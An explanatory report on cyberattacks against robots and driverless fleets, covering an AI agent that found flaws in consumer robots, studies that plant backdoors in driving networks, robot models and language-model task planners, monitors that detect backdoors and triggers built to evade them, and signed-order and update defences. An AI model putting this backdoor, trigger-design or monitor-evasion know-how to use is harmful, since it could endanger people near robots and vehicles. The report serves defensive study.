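Counts of flaws also depend on how hard people look, and AI tools have made looking easier. The most direct evidence for robots comes from *Cybersecurity AI*, most of whose authors work for the Spanish company Alias Robotics. They gave an AI agent the names of three products but no manuals or earlier research. The products were a Hookii robot mower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The agent looked for ways in and tested them with guidance from human operators, who stepped in when a test threatened to spread to a maker's cloud service.

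The agent helped find 38 flaws in about 7 hours. The authors estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours for the same machines, which makes the agent between three and five times as fast. The Hookii mower matters most for backend attacks. Every Hookii mower used the same login for the company's message server, which still had its default administrator password. Together these flaws gave access to 267 connected mowers and made it possible to send them commands. Yarbo's mowers had a very similar fault.

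Most of the flaws in the other two products worked at close range. Someone within Bluetooth range could send motor commands to the window cleaner without logging in, and might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass. Two of the exoskeleton's twelve flaws were found by reading the program code, and nobody confirmed them with a working attack.

The speed comparison is rough. Alias Robotics makes the agent and also develops defences for robots, so it benefits if people believe that attacks have become easy. The paper says its times are approximate and not controlled measurements. It also says that a separate human team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. That is far less than the "months of specialized security research" that the abstract says such flaws used to require, and it suggests that skilled people could already find flaws quickly in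 products this poorly protected.

AI may make a larger difference for people without security skills. One of the paper's contributors argues on the website of the security company IOActive (2026) that AI reduces both the expertise and the time an attacker needs. The study does not test the claim about expertise, because its operators were professionals. A better test would give the same robots and agent to people with no background in security. The closest evidence so far is anecdotal. Azdoufal discovered the DJI flaw by accident while using an AI coding assistant.

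Evidence from ordinary software points the same way and is stronger. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published results from a search by its Claude models for errors that make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the models found 11 of 21 known old errors when researchers simply pointed them at the code. They also found new errors, which matter more because the models' training data might have described the old ones. One was in Caliptra, an open design for security chips, and more than a hundred were in part of Linux, the operating system that runs Yarbo's mowers and many dashboard computers. These tests did not involve cars or robots, but those machines use a lot of the same software.

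Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that others have found. *Cybersecurity AI* cites work in which AI systems reproduced working attacks from public descriptions of flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Makers therefore have less time to repair a published flaw before someone misuses it. This is a particular problem for robots because so many of their published flaws have no confirmed repair.

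Easier searching will also distort the counts, because more flaws will appear in the databases even if the machines stay the same. Some flaws will still be missing. The Alias Robotics team reported the 38 flaws it found to the three makers but decided not to register them in the standard public list, because it thinks registration does little to get products repaired. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

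## Laboratory experiments on compromised learned controllers

Training a controller to drive carefully does not protect it from an intruder who controls the company's servers, because training shapes only the decisions that an unaltered network makes from genuine inputs. An intruder can alter the network, feed it false information, or replace its decisions before they reach the motors. Researchers have tried all three in the laboratory, and each could make a network or a small machine do things that its training should have prevented.

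The experiments are better evidence about neural networks than about road vehicles. Many used still images or simulations, and the physical tests used robot arms and toy cars.

### How a backdoor leaves test scores intact

A network learns from whatever examples it gets, so someone who can add examples can teach it a second rule. If one in ten training pictures of road signs has a small coloured square and a false label, the network learns to read ordinary signs correctly but give the false answer when the square is present. A test on ordinary signs will not reveal this, because none of them has the square.

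*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated such a backdoor, triggered by a Post-it-sized mark showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The altered networks read more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Certain neurons responded only to the mark while the others behaved as before, which helps explain why ordinary test scores hardly change.

An intruder may not need to tamper with the training. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers an intruder who already controls the computer that runs a finished network. This intruder can replace a very small part of the network with one that recognises a trigger. The same replacement can work on other networks with the same design, which matters for a fleet of identical cars.

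### VillainNet and a backdoor for stormy weather

A self-driving car could use different neural networks in different conditions. In a storm it drives slowly and has time to run a large, accurate network, but at speed in sunshine it needs a faster one. A design called a SuperNet combines these networks in one set of shared weights. It can contain up to 10^19 overlapping subnetworks, and the car can switch between them as conditions change.

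In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that each worked in one chosen subnetwork of a SuperNet and barely at all in most others. They put a red square on a tenth of the traffic-sign images used for training. When the square was present, the chosen subnetwork gave the attacker's answer 75% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the SuperNet and the target. All but one of the comparison subnetworks did so less than 7% of the time, and the exception did so 17% of the time. On ordinary signs, the chosen subnetworks were right 94% to 96% of the time, compared with about 96% before the attack.

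Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, announced a 99% success rate and said that checking a system for the backdoor would take 66 times as much computing power and time. The researchers considered such a check infeasible, but judging by their figures, a large company could probably run one.

If a fraction *p* of the subnetworks reveals the backdoor, an inspector who tests them at random needs 1/*p* tests on average to find one. The team sampled 1,000 subnetworks for each version of the attack and found between 4 and 67 that revealed it. The average number of tests therefore ranged from about 15 to 250, and 66 is the mean across the versions. An inspector who wanted a 95% chance of finding the backdoor would need

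$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

tests, or about 750 in the hardest case. The researchers ran their entire evaluation in about 100 hours on a university cluster with eight graphics processors, so 750 tests should be within a carmaker's means. Testing all 10^19 subnetworks would indeed be impossible, but random sampling makes that unnecessary.

An inspector's task is harder than the figure of 66 suggests, because Oygenblik and colleagues checked whether a subnetwork revealed the backdoor by running it on images that contained the trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger needs another way to recognise a poisoned subnetwork, and might test the right one without noticing anything.

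The storm was only an illustration. The experiments used still images and no vehicle, and did not test whether a car in bad weather would select the poisoned subnetwork. An attacker would need to know the rule the car uses to choose a subnetwork, and would have to get the altered weights into the maker's development process. The paper suggests they could get in through a poisoned public download, a dishonest employee or malicious software on the training servers. Someone who had broken into only the server that relays commands might have none of these routes.

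### Backdoors in robot models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *BadVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in such models that made simulated robots fail at their tasks in up to 100% of trials when the trigger was present. Everyday objects such as a mug and a stick worked as triggers. A model with the stick as its trigger still completed 93.3% of one set of tasks when the stick was absent.

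Making a robot fail is easier than making it carry out an attacker's plan. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks on the same three models. For every model, *BadVLA* caused failure in an average of at least 98% of trials. The paper's own attack, which aimed to make the robot perform a chosen sequence of movements, succeeded in 58.4% of trials on average, ranging from 100% on one set of tasks to 10% on another.

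Li and colleagues also tested their attack on a real robot arm. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations used to train it and used a blue cube together with a phrase in the instruction as the trigger. The arm's normal task was to put a blue cup on a plate. In half the trials with the trigger present, it carried out the attacker's task instead, such as dropping fried chicken in a rubbish bin. This is good evidence that the attack can work outside simulation, but an attacker could not rely on it to produce a particular result on the first attempt.

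A trigger that includes words is useful to an intruder in the backend, who can add the phrase to all of a robot's instructions at once if they pass through the company's server. The cube still has to be in front of the camera, but a backdoor that needed only words would work without anyone near the robot.

In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested such a backdoor in a robot's task planner. Robots often use a general language model on a central server, and a small set of additional trained numbers can adapt it to each robot's work. The researchers poisoned only those numbers. When the instruction contained a trigger word, all seven language models they tested produced the harmful plan at least 97% of the time. Without a trigger word, the planner gave the correct response at least 99.4% of the time.

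In a demonstration with a real robot arm on a wheeled base, the team included a trigger word in a request to serve an apple. The planner instead generated a plan to pick up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The language model was unmodified, so inspecting it alone would not have revealed the attack.

Al Nahian and colleagues also ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator, without trigger words. With one of the language models, Llama 2, the average success rate was 68.8% for a planner trained on clean data and 70.7% for the poisoned one. Success rates on individual tasks differed much more, falling from 91.4% to 69.9% for reading a book and rising from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. A tester who compared the planners task by task would have noticed a change, but this would not have proved tampering, because ordinary retraining can cause similar shifts.

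### Triggers that occur in traffic

A driving system may plan its movements using a world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned a world model so that a delivery rider in a yellow helmet would disappear from its predictions. The driving system then planned as though the road were clear. This happened in 86.2% of tests with the intended rider, and in the paper's illustrated example, the car drove straight on and collided. In scenes without such a rider, the poisoned model predicted about as accurately as a clean one.

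The trigger was less precise than the attacker would want. A rider in blue clothes activated the fault in 24.6% of tests, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. If a clean model rarely makes this mistake, a test with enough cyclists would probably reveal the fault. The engineers might blame poor training data and correct the fault without suspecting an attack.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a backdoor that became active when nearby cars moved in a particular pattern, so the trigger did not appear in any single image. The researchers used five driving agents that had learned from recorded driving, and trained them not to respond to similar patterns. A tester looking for suspicious stickers or objects would miss this kind of trigger.

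Such a trigger is impractical against a whole fleet because the attacker must drive several cars near each target. A common object can act as a trigger without the attacker's cars nearby. If a poisoned update reached every car of one model, delivery riders would set off the fault in many cities, though the attacker could not choose when.

| Experiment | Trigger | Result with trigger | Ordinary performance | Tested on |
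|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oygenblik and colleagues, traffic signs | Red square | Attacker's answer in 75–99.6% of cases | 94–96% correct, against about 96% before | Still images |
| *BadVLA* | Mug, stick or other object | Task failure in up to 100% of trials | 93.3% success on one set of tasks | Simulated robots |
| Li and colleagues | Object and phrase | Chosen movements in 58.4% of simulated trials and 50% of real ones | Designed to remain normal | Simulation and a real arm |
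| Al Nahian and colleagues | Word in the instruction | Harmful plan in at least 97% of cases | At least 99.4% correct | Language models, with a demonstration on a real arm |
| *BadDreamer* | Rider in a yellow helmet | Unsafe driving plan in 86.2% of tests | Prediction error comparable | A driving model's predictions and plans |

### False information from the cloud

An intruder can also give the network false information without altering the network itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) tested an extreme case, in which a server did nearly all the driving. A Duckiebot, a small robot car used for teaching, sent its camera images to the server, which searched them for signs, vehicles and lane markings and sent back speed and steering commands.

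In one experiment, an attacker inside the server's software altered the images in ways a person would not notice. The network's precision (the share of reported objects that were really there) fell from 73% to 22%, and its recall (the share of real objects it found) fell from 68% to 15%. The researchers did not measure the effect on the car's driving.

The driving errors came from a separate experiment in which the researchers delayed or dropped messages between the car and the server. They drove the car around a track with three stop signs. It stopped at all three with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but at 250 milliseconds it left its lane and failed to complete laps. The paper's table shows the car missing every stop sign at 150 milliseconds, but according to the text, violations only began to appear at that delay. The text and table also conflict on whether losing 0.5% of messages caused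 a missed stop.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel tested no defence. Their results support keeping the driving software on board the car, because the car failed at delays similar to those Waymo reports for messages to its remote staff. The results offer much less guidance on robotaxis, which already drive themselves. The image attack was also more complicated than a real intruder would need, because someone who controlled that server could have sent the car a false steering command directly. Better training of the network would not have prevented this.

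*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) offers a closer comparison with a self-driving car. It simulated a self-driving car that also used sensor data shared by other cars. False data made the car brake without cause on 9 of 12 roads. The car slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h within a second, about half as strong as hard braking on a dry road.

The researchers also used false data to make a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the car's lane appear to be outside it. The car braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. The false data came from another car, but a company server that relayed such data could presumably alter it in the same way.

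The team's defence, PoseGuard, detected the false data in all 22 runs. That is encouraging, but the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence. An attacker who knew how PoseGuard worked might find false data that it would accept.

### Attacks after the intruder is inside

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's computer, the point where most demonstrations on real cars ended. The attacker also knew everything about the vehicle's neural network and could change data passing between the camera, the network and the motor controller, but could not touch the hardware. The experiments therefore show only what an attacker could do with this access and knowledge, not how they would get it.

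The researchers used two small research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their measurements on the Yahboom. It followed a marked track at 1 to 2 metres per second, using one camera and a neural network that chose a point on the road to steer towards. Each run had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The team made ten runs for each attack and measured how far the steering differed from normal, in the units of the vehicle's steering command.

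| What the attacker changed | Mean steering deviation | Increase in processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | – |
| The network's output | 0.723 | 2.1% |
| The camera image, through repeated small calculated changes | 0.419 | 3,360% |
| The camera image, replaced with an artificial one | 0.342 | 9.0% |
| The camera image, through one small calculated change | 0.272 | 23.8% |
| The timing, by dropping images | 0.083 | 25.3% |
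| The timing, by adding delays | 0.067 | 1,317% |

Replacing the network's output produced the largest average deviation and slowed the computer least. The network worked as trained, but the vehicle followed the attacker's numbers instead of the network's, so better training would have made no difference.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the spread of results for this attack was almost as large as their average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.226 to 1.220. Even the lower end is more than ten times the normal deviation, so it is reasonable to conclude that the attack changed the steering, but not that it was reliably worse than the others.

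The calculations needed to alter the images repeatedly also overloaded the vehicle's computer, which processed 68.5% fewer images per second. An engineer watching the computer's workload would notice that attack quickly but could easily miss one that changed only the output.

Nguyen and colleagues ran their tests without added defences so that they could measure each attack by itself. The vehicles already had some built-in limits, but the paper reports that large changes to the output triggered them in only 1.8% of trials, so the limits stopped very few attacks. The researchers propose that the motor controller should check who sent a command and refuse sudden or extreme changes.

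### Why a refusal does not stop an intruder

Developers train many language models to refuse dangerous requests, so a robot that uses one may refuse to hurt somebody. Researchers have nevertheless used prompts to get such robots to act unsafely. Better training could make that harder, but an intruder on the company's servers might not have to overcome the model's training.

A model's refusal protects people only if commands have to go through that model. Suppose a household robot's language model refuses to swing a pan at someone. If the arm also accepts movement commands from the company's server, an intruder can send the command directly, much as Makris did with the Yarbo mowers. An intruder who can install software could also replace the model with one that never refuses.

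Refusals can also fail when the request does reach the model. Feng and colleagues point out that filters for harmful text do not check whether a movement is physically safe. "Move the arm to the left" contains no harmful language, but the movement could injure a child standing there. A model that received false camera data might have no information that would lead it to refuse.

Safety training still makes accidents less likely and limits what an intruder can do with ordinary orders, such as a false destination. It does not control who can change the weights, the inputs or the commands to the motors. Protecting against such changes requires access controls and limits on motion that do not depend on the network.

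### Finding a tampered controller

A signature check can catch a controller file that somebody swapped or changed after the maker signed it, but not one that already contained a backdoor. A check done only during installation also misses later changes by an intruder who controls the car's computer.

Makers can test how a controller behaves before they sign it, but a test finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something close to it. Testers can include common objects, unusual weather and odd instructions, but not every combination of a word, an object and a movement. Driving a car with a poisoned controller for another million kilometres would reveal little about the backdoor if the trigger never appeared.

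Another approach, *TMT* (2026), monitors the numbers inside a robot's neural network as it runs and raises an alarm when they differ too much from those in normal runs. It checks both the data entering the network's main layers and how the data change from one layer to the next. It does not require advance knowledge of the trigger.

The researchers tested the monitor on tasks it had not encountered before. It detected every triggered run of the *BadVLA* attack and raised false alarms in 0.57% of normal runs. For an attack that gave the robot a different goal, it detected 83.4% of triggered runs and raised false alarms in 8.57% of normal ones. That rate would interrupt about one normal task in twelve, which many owners would not tolerate. For an attack that made the robot open its gripper, it detected 73.6% of triggered runs and raised no false alarms. On a real robot arm, it caught every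 triggered run without a false alarm.

The monitor misses a quarter of attacks, and a robot that drops a knife during those attacks is still dangerous. The monitor also needs normal runs that the defender can trust, and its second part is adjusted after the first part has caught an attack.

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor by retraining. The researchers trained the poisoned network to behave in scenes with the trigger as it already did in normal scenes. The retrained network completed 92.2% to 95.5% of its tasks despite the trigger, and its normal success rate changed by no more than 2.2%. This method needs matching scenes with and without the trigger, so it repairs backdoors that someone has already found.

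Attackers can also design backdoors to avoid detection. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes triggers that combine the robot's own position with images or words, including some that a further instruction can suppress. Two of these designs succeeded in 63% to 71% of attempts, while performance on normal tasks remained perfect. They reduced the detection rate of one standard method from 96–98% to 1–18%. *TMT* is a different, newer monitor, so this result does not show that it would fail as badly.

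For robots that plan in words, *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second language model to judge each plan before the robot carries it out. This model could catch a plan to cut someone's hand even if nobody knew what had triggered the plan. Like the *TMT* monitor, it would need to run where the intruder could not reach it, and it would not check commands sent straight to the motors.

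### From toy cars to road vehicles

Some of these findings apply to road vehicles almost by logic. If a steering unit follows commands from anyone who can reach it, a good driving network does not protect the car, as Miller and Valasek confirmed on a real Jeep. Backdoors can survive ordinary tests in many kinds of neural network, so there is little reason to think driving networks are exempt.

The success rates are much less transferable to a robotaxi, which combines several cameras with other sensors, follows objects over time, and may check a planned path before driving it. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks hid objects from a recognition network more than 70% of the time but could still fail to change what a complete driving system did. A network that misses a stop sign in one image may recognise it in the next, or the car's map may already include the sign.

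The real danger could be smaller or greater than the toy experiments suggest. A car on the road has more equipment for catching an error, but its speed leaves much less room for one. Steering that takes a toy off its track at 2 metres per second could take a car into oncoming traffic at 50 km/h. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure collisions or how far their vehicle strayed from its path, so their steering figures cannot be converted into a risk of injury.

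None of these experiments put a tampered network into a full-size self-driving car. A convincing test would run such a car on a closed track, with its usual sensors and safety checks switched on, and count how often the car hit a dummy. The test should also include a run in which an intruder controls the computer that performs those checks.

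## Who may command the machine: remote assistance, signed orders and controlled updates

A machine needs rules about which orders to accept and from whom, however well its controller is trained. Operators have described such rules in letters and testimony to Congress, and engineers have published designs for signed orders and updates. Outsiders have tested few of these rules and designs on working vehicles.

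### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person answers the car's questions while the car does the driving. In remote driving, that person steers and brakes, so any delay on the link delays the steering and braking. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres, can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant's answer can arrive that late without much harm, provided the car checks the road again before it moves.

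Waymo's remote staff assist its cars but, with one narrow exception, do not drive them. *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), Waymo's statement for the Senate hearing of 4 February, covered crash statistics, jobs and software approval but not remote staff. At the hearing, Peña confirmed that people, some of them in the Philippines, help the cars, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026).

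Waymo's letter to Markey, sent 13 days later, is more specific. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond only when a car sends a query, which may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean. The car resolves most queries itself before anyone answers. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Only this team can use the 2 mph tool, which uses fixed steering angles to move a stopped car from a lane onto the shoulder of a fast road.

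The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the senior team can move a stopped vehicle. That may be true of the tool used to move it, but an assistant's answer can also make a stopped car set off, as it did beside the school bus in Austin. Assistants can also advise a car on delicate manoeuvres. The NTSB says that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The student had already walked clear with minor injuries.

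A false instruction to pull over would be far more dangerous if someone were under the car. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman about 6 metres while pulling over after a collision. No one had instructed it to move, and its software had misjudged where she was, so an on-board check might also have failed to stop a malicious instruction.

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, while Waymo's limit is 2 mph. A car has 25 times as much kinetic energy at 10 mph as at 2 mph. In its letter, Tesla says in one answer that staff can take over only at 2 mph or less, and in another that the car must be stationary. The car also limits acceleration and checks its own condition and the quality of the connection.

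Tesla's remote staff have crashed at least three cars. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes crashes into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025, a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026 and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph in May 2026. Markey had asked Tesla for every crash in which remote staff played a part, but Tesla did not answer that question in its March 2026 reply. The first two crashes became public in May 2026.

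Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but those reports would rarely mention interventions that didn't, and Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over. The crashes are better evidence about the on-board checks. All three happened below 10 mph, so nothing suggests that the speed limit failed. But no check stopped the operators from driving into a fence and a barricade, and the conditions in Tesla's letter don't include collision prevention. An intruder who took control might therefore be able to hit a person, unless the software treats people differently from fences.

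The other five operators told Markey that their staff do not drive the vehicles remotely. Aurora makes the best security argument for this, which is that neither an employee nor a hacker can use a function its trucks don't have. That argument no longer applies if someone installs software that adds the function.

| Operator | Strongest order that remote staff can give | Where they work | Stated protection of accounts |
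|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Suggest a path; move a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Physical login device, company computers |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Physical login device |
| Aurora | Offer information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Recorded sessions tied to a user's identity |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Michigan | Second login check, regular access reviews |
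| Motional | Suggest a path; direct the car to move or stop | Nevada | Minimum necessary access, separated duties |
| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | Second login check, private wireless network |

### A false "yes" at a junction

Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out and a parked lorry hides part of the road to the left. The car sends a picture to a remote helper to check whether the junction is clear. An intruder who has hijacked the helper's account replies that it is, although another car is approaching at 50 km/h.

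The login check doesn't stop the intruder, because the account is genuine. The robotaxi should next check that the answer matches a question it sent and has not expired. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired and unauthorised commands, but the intruder's answer has not expired and comes from an authorised account.

If the car's own sensors detect the approaching vehicle, the planner should wait, whatever the helper answered. Waymo's letter links to a video in which a Waymo car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. The company says it validates such refusals in every software release.

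The lorry makes this harder. Suppose the robotaxi sets off at 2 metres per second squared and its sensors detect the other car only after two seconds, when the robotaxi has moved 4 metres and the other car is 30 metres away. The robotaxi brakes at 7 metres per second squared and stops about a metre further on, with its front in the other car's lane. The other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard, but needs about 35 metres to stop and hits the robotaxi at about 29 km/h. With 40 metres of clear view, the driver would have stopped in time.

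A car is most likely to ask for help when its sensors or software can't determine what to do, which is also when it is least able to check the answer. It could compensate by edging forward at walking pace whatever the answer. At 1 metre per second, it could stop within about 7 centimetres after detecting a danger. The letters contain no explanation of whether a "yes" makes a car less cautious.

Detecting obstacles doesn't help a car answer a question about what something means, such as the one about the school bus in Austin. The NTSB counted five other vehicles, with human drivers, that passed the same bus that morning. An operator could measure the danger by sending false answers to a car on a closed track while dummies emerge from behind a parked lorry, but the letters don't mention any such test.

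### Staff abroad, stolen accounts and insiders

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and no other operator that Markey questioned uses staff abroad. Markey's office objects that foreign laws might govern these assistants' work in place of US rules on cybersecurity and data. According to The Star, Representative Carter asked the US Transportation Department to investigate, citing national security among other concerns.

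Waymo replied that only staff in the United States handle the most complex tasks, and that the company directly supervises the contractors who employ the other staff. Staff work in restricted rooms without personal devices. Waymo also cited a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a certification company, whose auditors spent several days at one site. They examined training and daily work, and whether the work counted as assistance under an industry standard. Waymo says the audit covered cybersecurity but does not mention any attempt to break in.

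A remote assistant's location matters for some threats. A foreign government can put pressure on people who live under its laws, and US police can't easily search an office abroad. Location matters much less for a stolen account, which a thief may be able to use from anywhere, or for an honest mistake. For example, the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan.

Waymo and Tesla both require a physical device at login, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to get in. Such a device would probably have stopped the man in Austin who disabled more than 100 cars through a colleague's account. It gives little protection once an intruder controls a computer where an employee is already logged in.

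A dishonest employee passes all these checks. The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving each account only the powers its holder needs. A Waymo assistant's account can use only the functions its holder has passed a test for, and assistants can't access the system that enforces this. Tesla's staff can't choose which car they connect to, because software assigns the requests. If Waymo spread its requests evenly among 70 assistants, one dishonest assistant would receive about 1.4% of them and could not pick the car.

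Companies also record what their staff do. May Mobility records its employees' screens, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Recording may deter employees from misusing their access and will help identify a culprit, but a weekly audit happens too late to stop a car that has been sent into a junction.

Someone who controls the server can bypass most of these limits, because the company's own systems assign the requests and store the permissions. Hughes had that kind of control at Tesla in 2017. To resist it, the car needs a way to check orders without relying on the server.

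### How a signed order works

A digital signature lets the car check who signed an order and whether it has changed since. The person who gives the order holds a private key, ideally inside a chip that can use the key but never reveals it. The car stores a matching public key. To sign an order, the chip calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key. The car then uses the public key to confirm that the signature fits the order. If anyone changes even one character of the order on the way, the check fails.

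The car has to check more than the signature, because an intruder could copy a genuine order and send it again later. Each order should therefore name one car, carry a number that never repeats and expire soon after it is due. The car should also check that the key is authorized for that kind of order. A helper's key might be valid for answering questions but not for changing a destination. Finally, the car should check its own state, such as whether it is stationary.

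None of the seven letters describes signing each order separately. Waymo, Tesla and May Mobility describe authenticated connections, but these don't stop an attacker who has taken over the server. If each helper's login device also signed the helper's answers, the attacker could relay those answers to the car but not forge new ones.

Even then, an intruder could deceive an honest helper. The pictures come from the server, so the intruder could show the helper an old picture of the empty junction, and the helper would mistakenly sign a "yes". To prevent this, the car would have to sign its pictures along with the time they were taken, and the helper's computer would have to check them without relying on the server.

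Household robots need separate keys too, unlike Yarbo's mowers, which all shared one secret. A thief who extracts one mower's private key can then impersonate only that mower. The company needs to store only the public keys, which can't be used to impersonate anything.

The right to give orders could also stay with the owner. The owner would press a button on the robot to pair it with a phone, which would then sign every order. An intruder on the server could block these orders but not forge them. If the company can authorise a replacement for a lost phone from its server, an intruder there can do the same, so the owner should have to press the button again to pair the new phone.

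### Why one stolen key is not enough under Uptane

Updates need stronger protection than ordinary orders because a malicious update can remove the security checks. Installation under Uptane, the two-repository update standard, works roughly as follows.

1. The carmaker's staff sign a description of each approved file, including its length and hash, with keys that they should keep offline. The image repository publishes the description.
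2. The car sends the second repository, called the director, a signed list of the software on its control units.
3. The director chooses the files that this car should install and signs the choice. Its key normally has to stay online, because it prepares instructions for each car.
4. The car's main update computer checks both sets of signatures. It also rejects descriptions that have expired or are older than the ones it already has.
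5. It compares the two descriptions of each file, and allows installation only if they agree and the downloaded file matches them.

A thief with only the director's key can't get a malicious file past this comparison, because the image repository has no matching description. The thief can still choose among genuine files and might combine versions that nobody has tested together. A thief with only the image repository's keys could approve a malicious file but not direct any car to install it. The main update computer needs particular protection, because simple control units may check only the director's signature and rely on that computer for the other checks.

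Another set of keys, the root keys, lets the company cancel a stolen key and replace it. The company can require several root keys to do this, such as any three of five held by different people.

The benefit of requiring two keys depends on keeping them apart. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of stealing each key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If one administrator's account opens both systems, that chance is close to 1%. Under Uptane, which specifies what the car must check, the carmaker still decides who can reach the keys.

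Anyone can examine Uptane's design, so it is better evidence than a company's assurance about a secret system. But the design doesn't show that a particular car follows it correctly, and ordinary flaws around a signature check can defeat the check, as they did in Tesla's gateway in 2017.

### When an intruder captures the signing system

A signature gives no protection if an intruder alters the software before the company signs it, because every car then accepts the altered version. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders added hidden code to an update while the systems of SolarWinds, a US maker of network management software, were assembling it. SolarWinds signed the update, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

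Uptane would not have stopped such an update, because both repositories would have described the same bad file. For the same reason, it would not stop a learned controller that somebody poisoned during training.

Two-person approval, which Moravy says Tesla requires, protects against one dishonest engineer or one stolen key, but helps much less if both people approve a file from the same compromised system. It would be safer for them to build the program separately, on two computers that share no administrator, and compare the hashes before signing.

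That works only if the same source code produces an identical file each time. Engineers can arrange this for ordinary programs, but it is harder with neural networks. Repeating the training is expensive and often gives slightly different weights, so the second person has no exact hash to compare. The people who approve a learned controller depend more on behavioural tests and records of the training data.

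Waymo issues no software update without a three-level review. According to Peña, the heads of twelve kinds of safety assessment report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a board. The board consists of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives.

Peña describes the process as a road safety measure and does not explain how it connects with the signing keys. If the signing system can sign a file without the board's approval, an intruder who controls it can bypass the board. If it needs a signature from each level, the intruder must steal several keys or persuade several people to approve the wrong file.

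### Limits on mass orders

An operator seldom needs to send thousands of cars the same order within a minute. A server could therefore limit each account to 50 destination changes an hour. An intruder with one stolen account would then need 200 hours to redirect 10,000 cars, and somebody would probably notice long before that.

An intruder who controls the server can remove the limit. A car can't easily enforce the limit either, because it has no record of the orders other cars have received. A separate system therefore has to do the counting and add its own signature to each order, and the cars have to reject orders without that signature. The server's administrators should have no access to this system.

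An operator may want the whole fleet off the road at once after an earthquake or after finding a dangerous fault. Two people with separate keys could authorise a mass order as an exception. They should still only be able to send a mild order, such as "park at the next suitable place", because thousands of cars stopping where they are could block far more streets than the stranded robotaxis did in San Francisco.

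### Releasing an update to 1% of the fleet first

With a staged release, a company sends an update to a few vehicles and waits before sending it to the rest. In a fleet of 10,000, a first stage of 1% would be 100 vehicles. If the update disables all of them, the company can still withhold it from the other 9,900. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026. A 1% stage for that fleet would be about 45 cars.

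A small first stage is much worse at revealing rare faults. If each vehicle has a probability *q* of showing the fault on any day, the chance that *n* vehicles reveal it at least once in *d* days is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^{nd}$$

A fault that appears once in 1,000 vehicle-days has only a 9.5% chance of showing up on the first day in a group of 100 vehicles, and a 63% chance of showing up within ten days. A first stage of 45 cars would need about 22 days to reach 63%.

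Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how long a driving fault can persist. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator is reviewing whether a software repair worked. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished repairing all the affected cars. A robotaxi may seldom meet a bus that is loading children, so a small group of cars could drive for weeks without showing whether such a repair works.

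An attacker can also get around the stages. Malicious code could stay inactive until a date when the whole fleet was likely to have it, so the first 100 vehicles would behave normally throughout the trial. An intruder who controls the release system could skip the stages and send the update to every vehicle at once.

Vehicles could enforce a staged rollout themselves. If each vehicle in a fleet of 10,000 waited a random time of up to 100 days after an update's signed release date, only about 100 would install it on the first day, whatever the server ordered. The same rule would delay urgent repairs, leaving about 5,000 vehicles with a known flaw after 50 days. A company could let two people with separate keys shorten the wait, but an intruder with both keys could shorten it too.

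## Limits that hold whatever the software asks for

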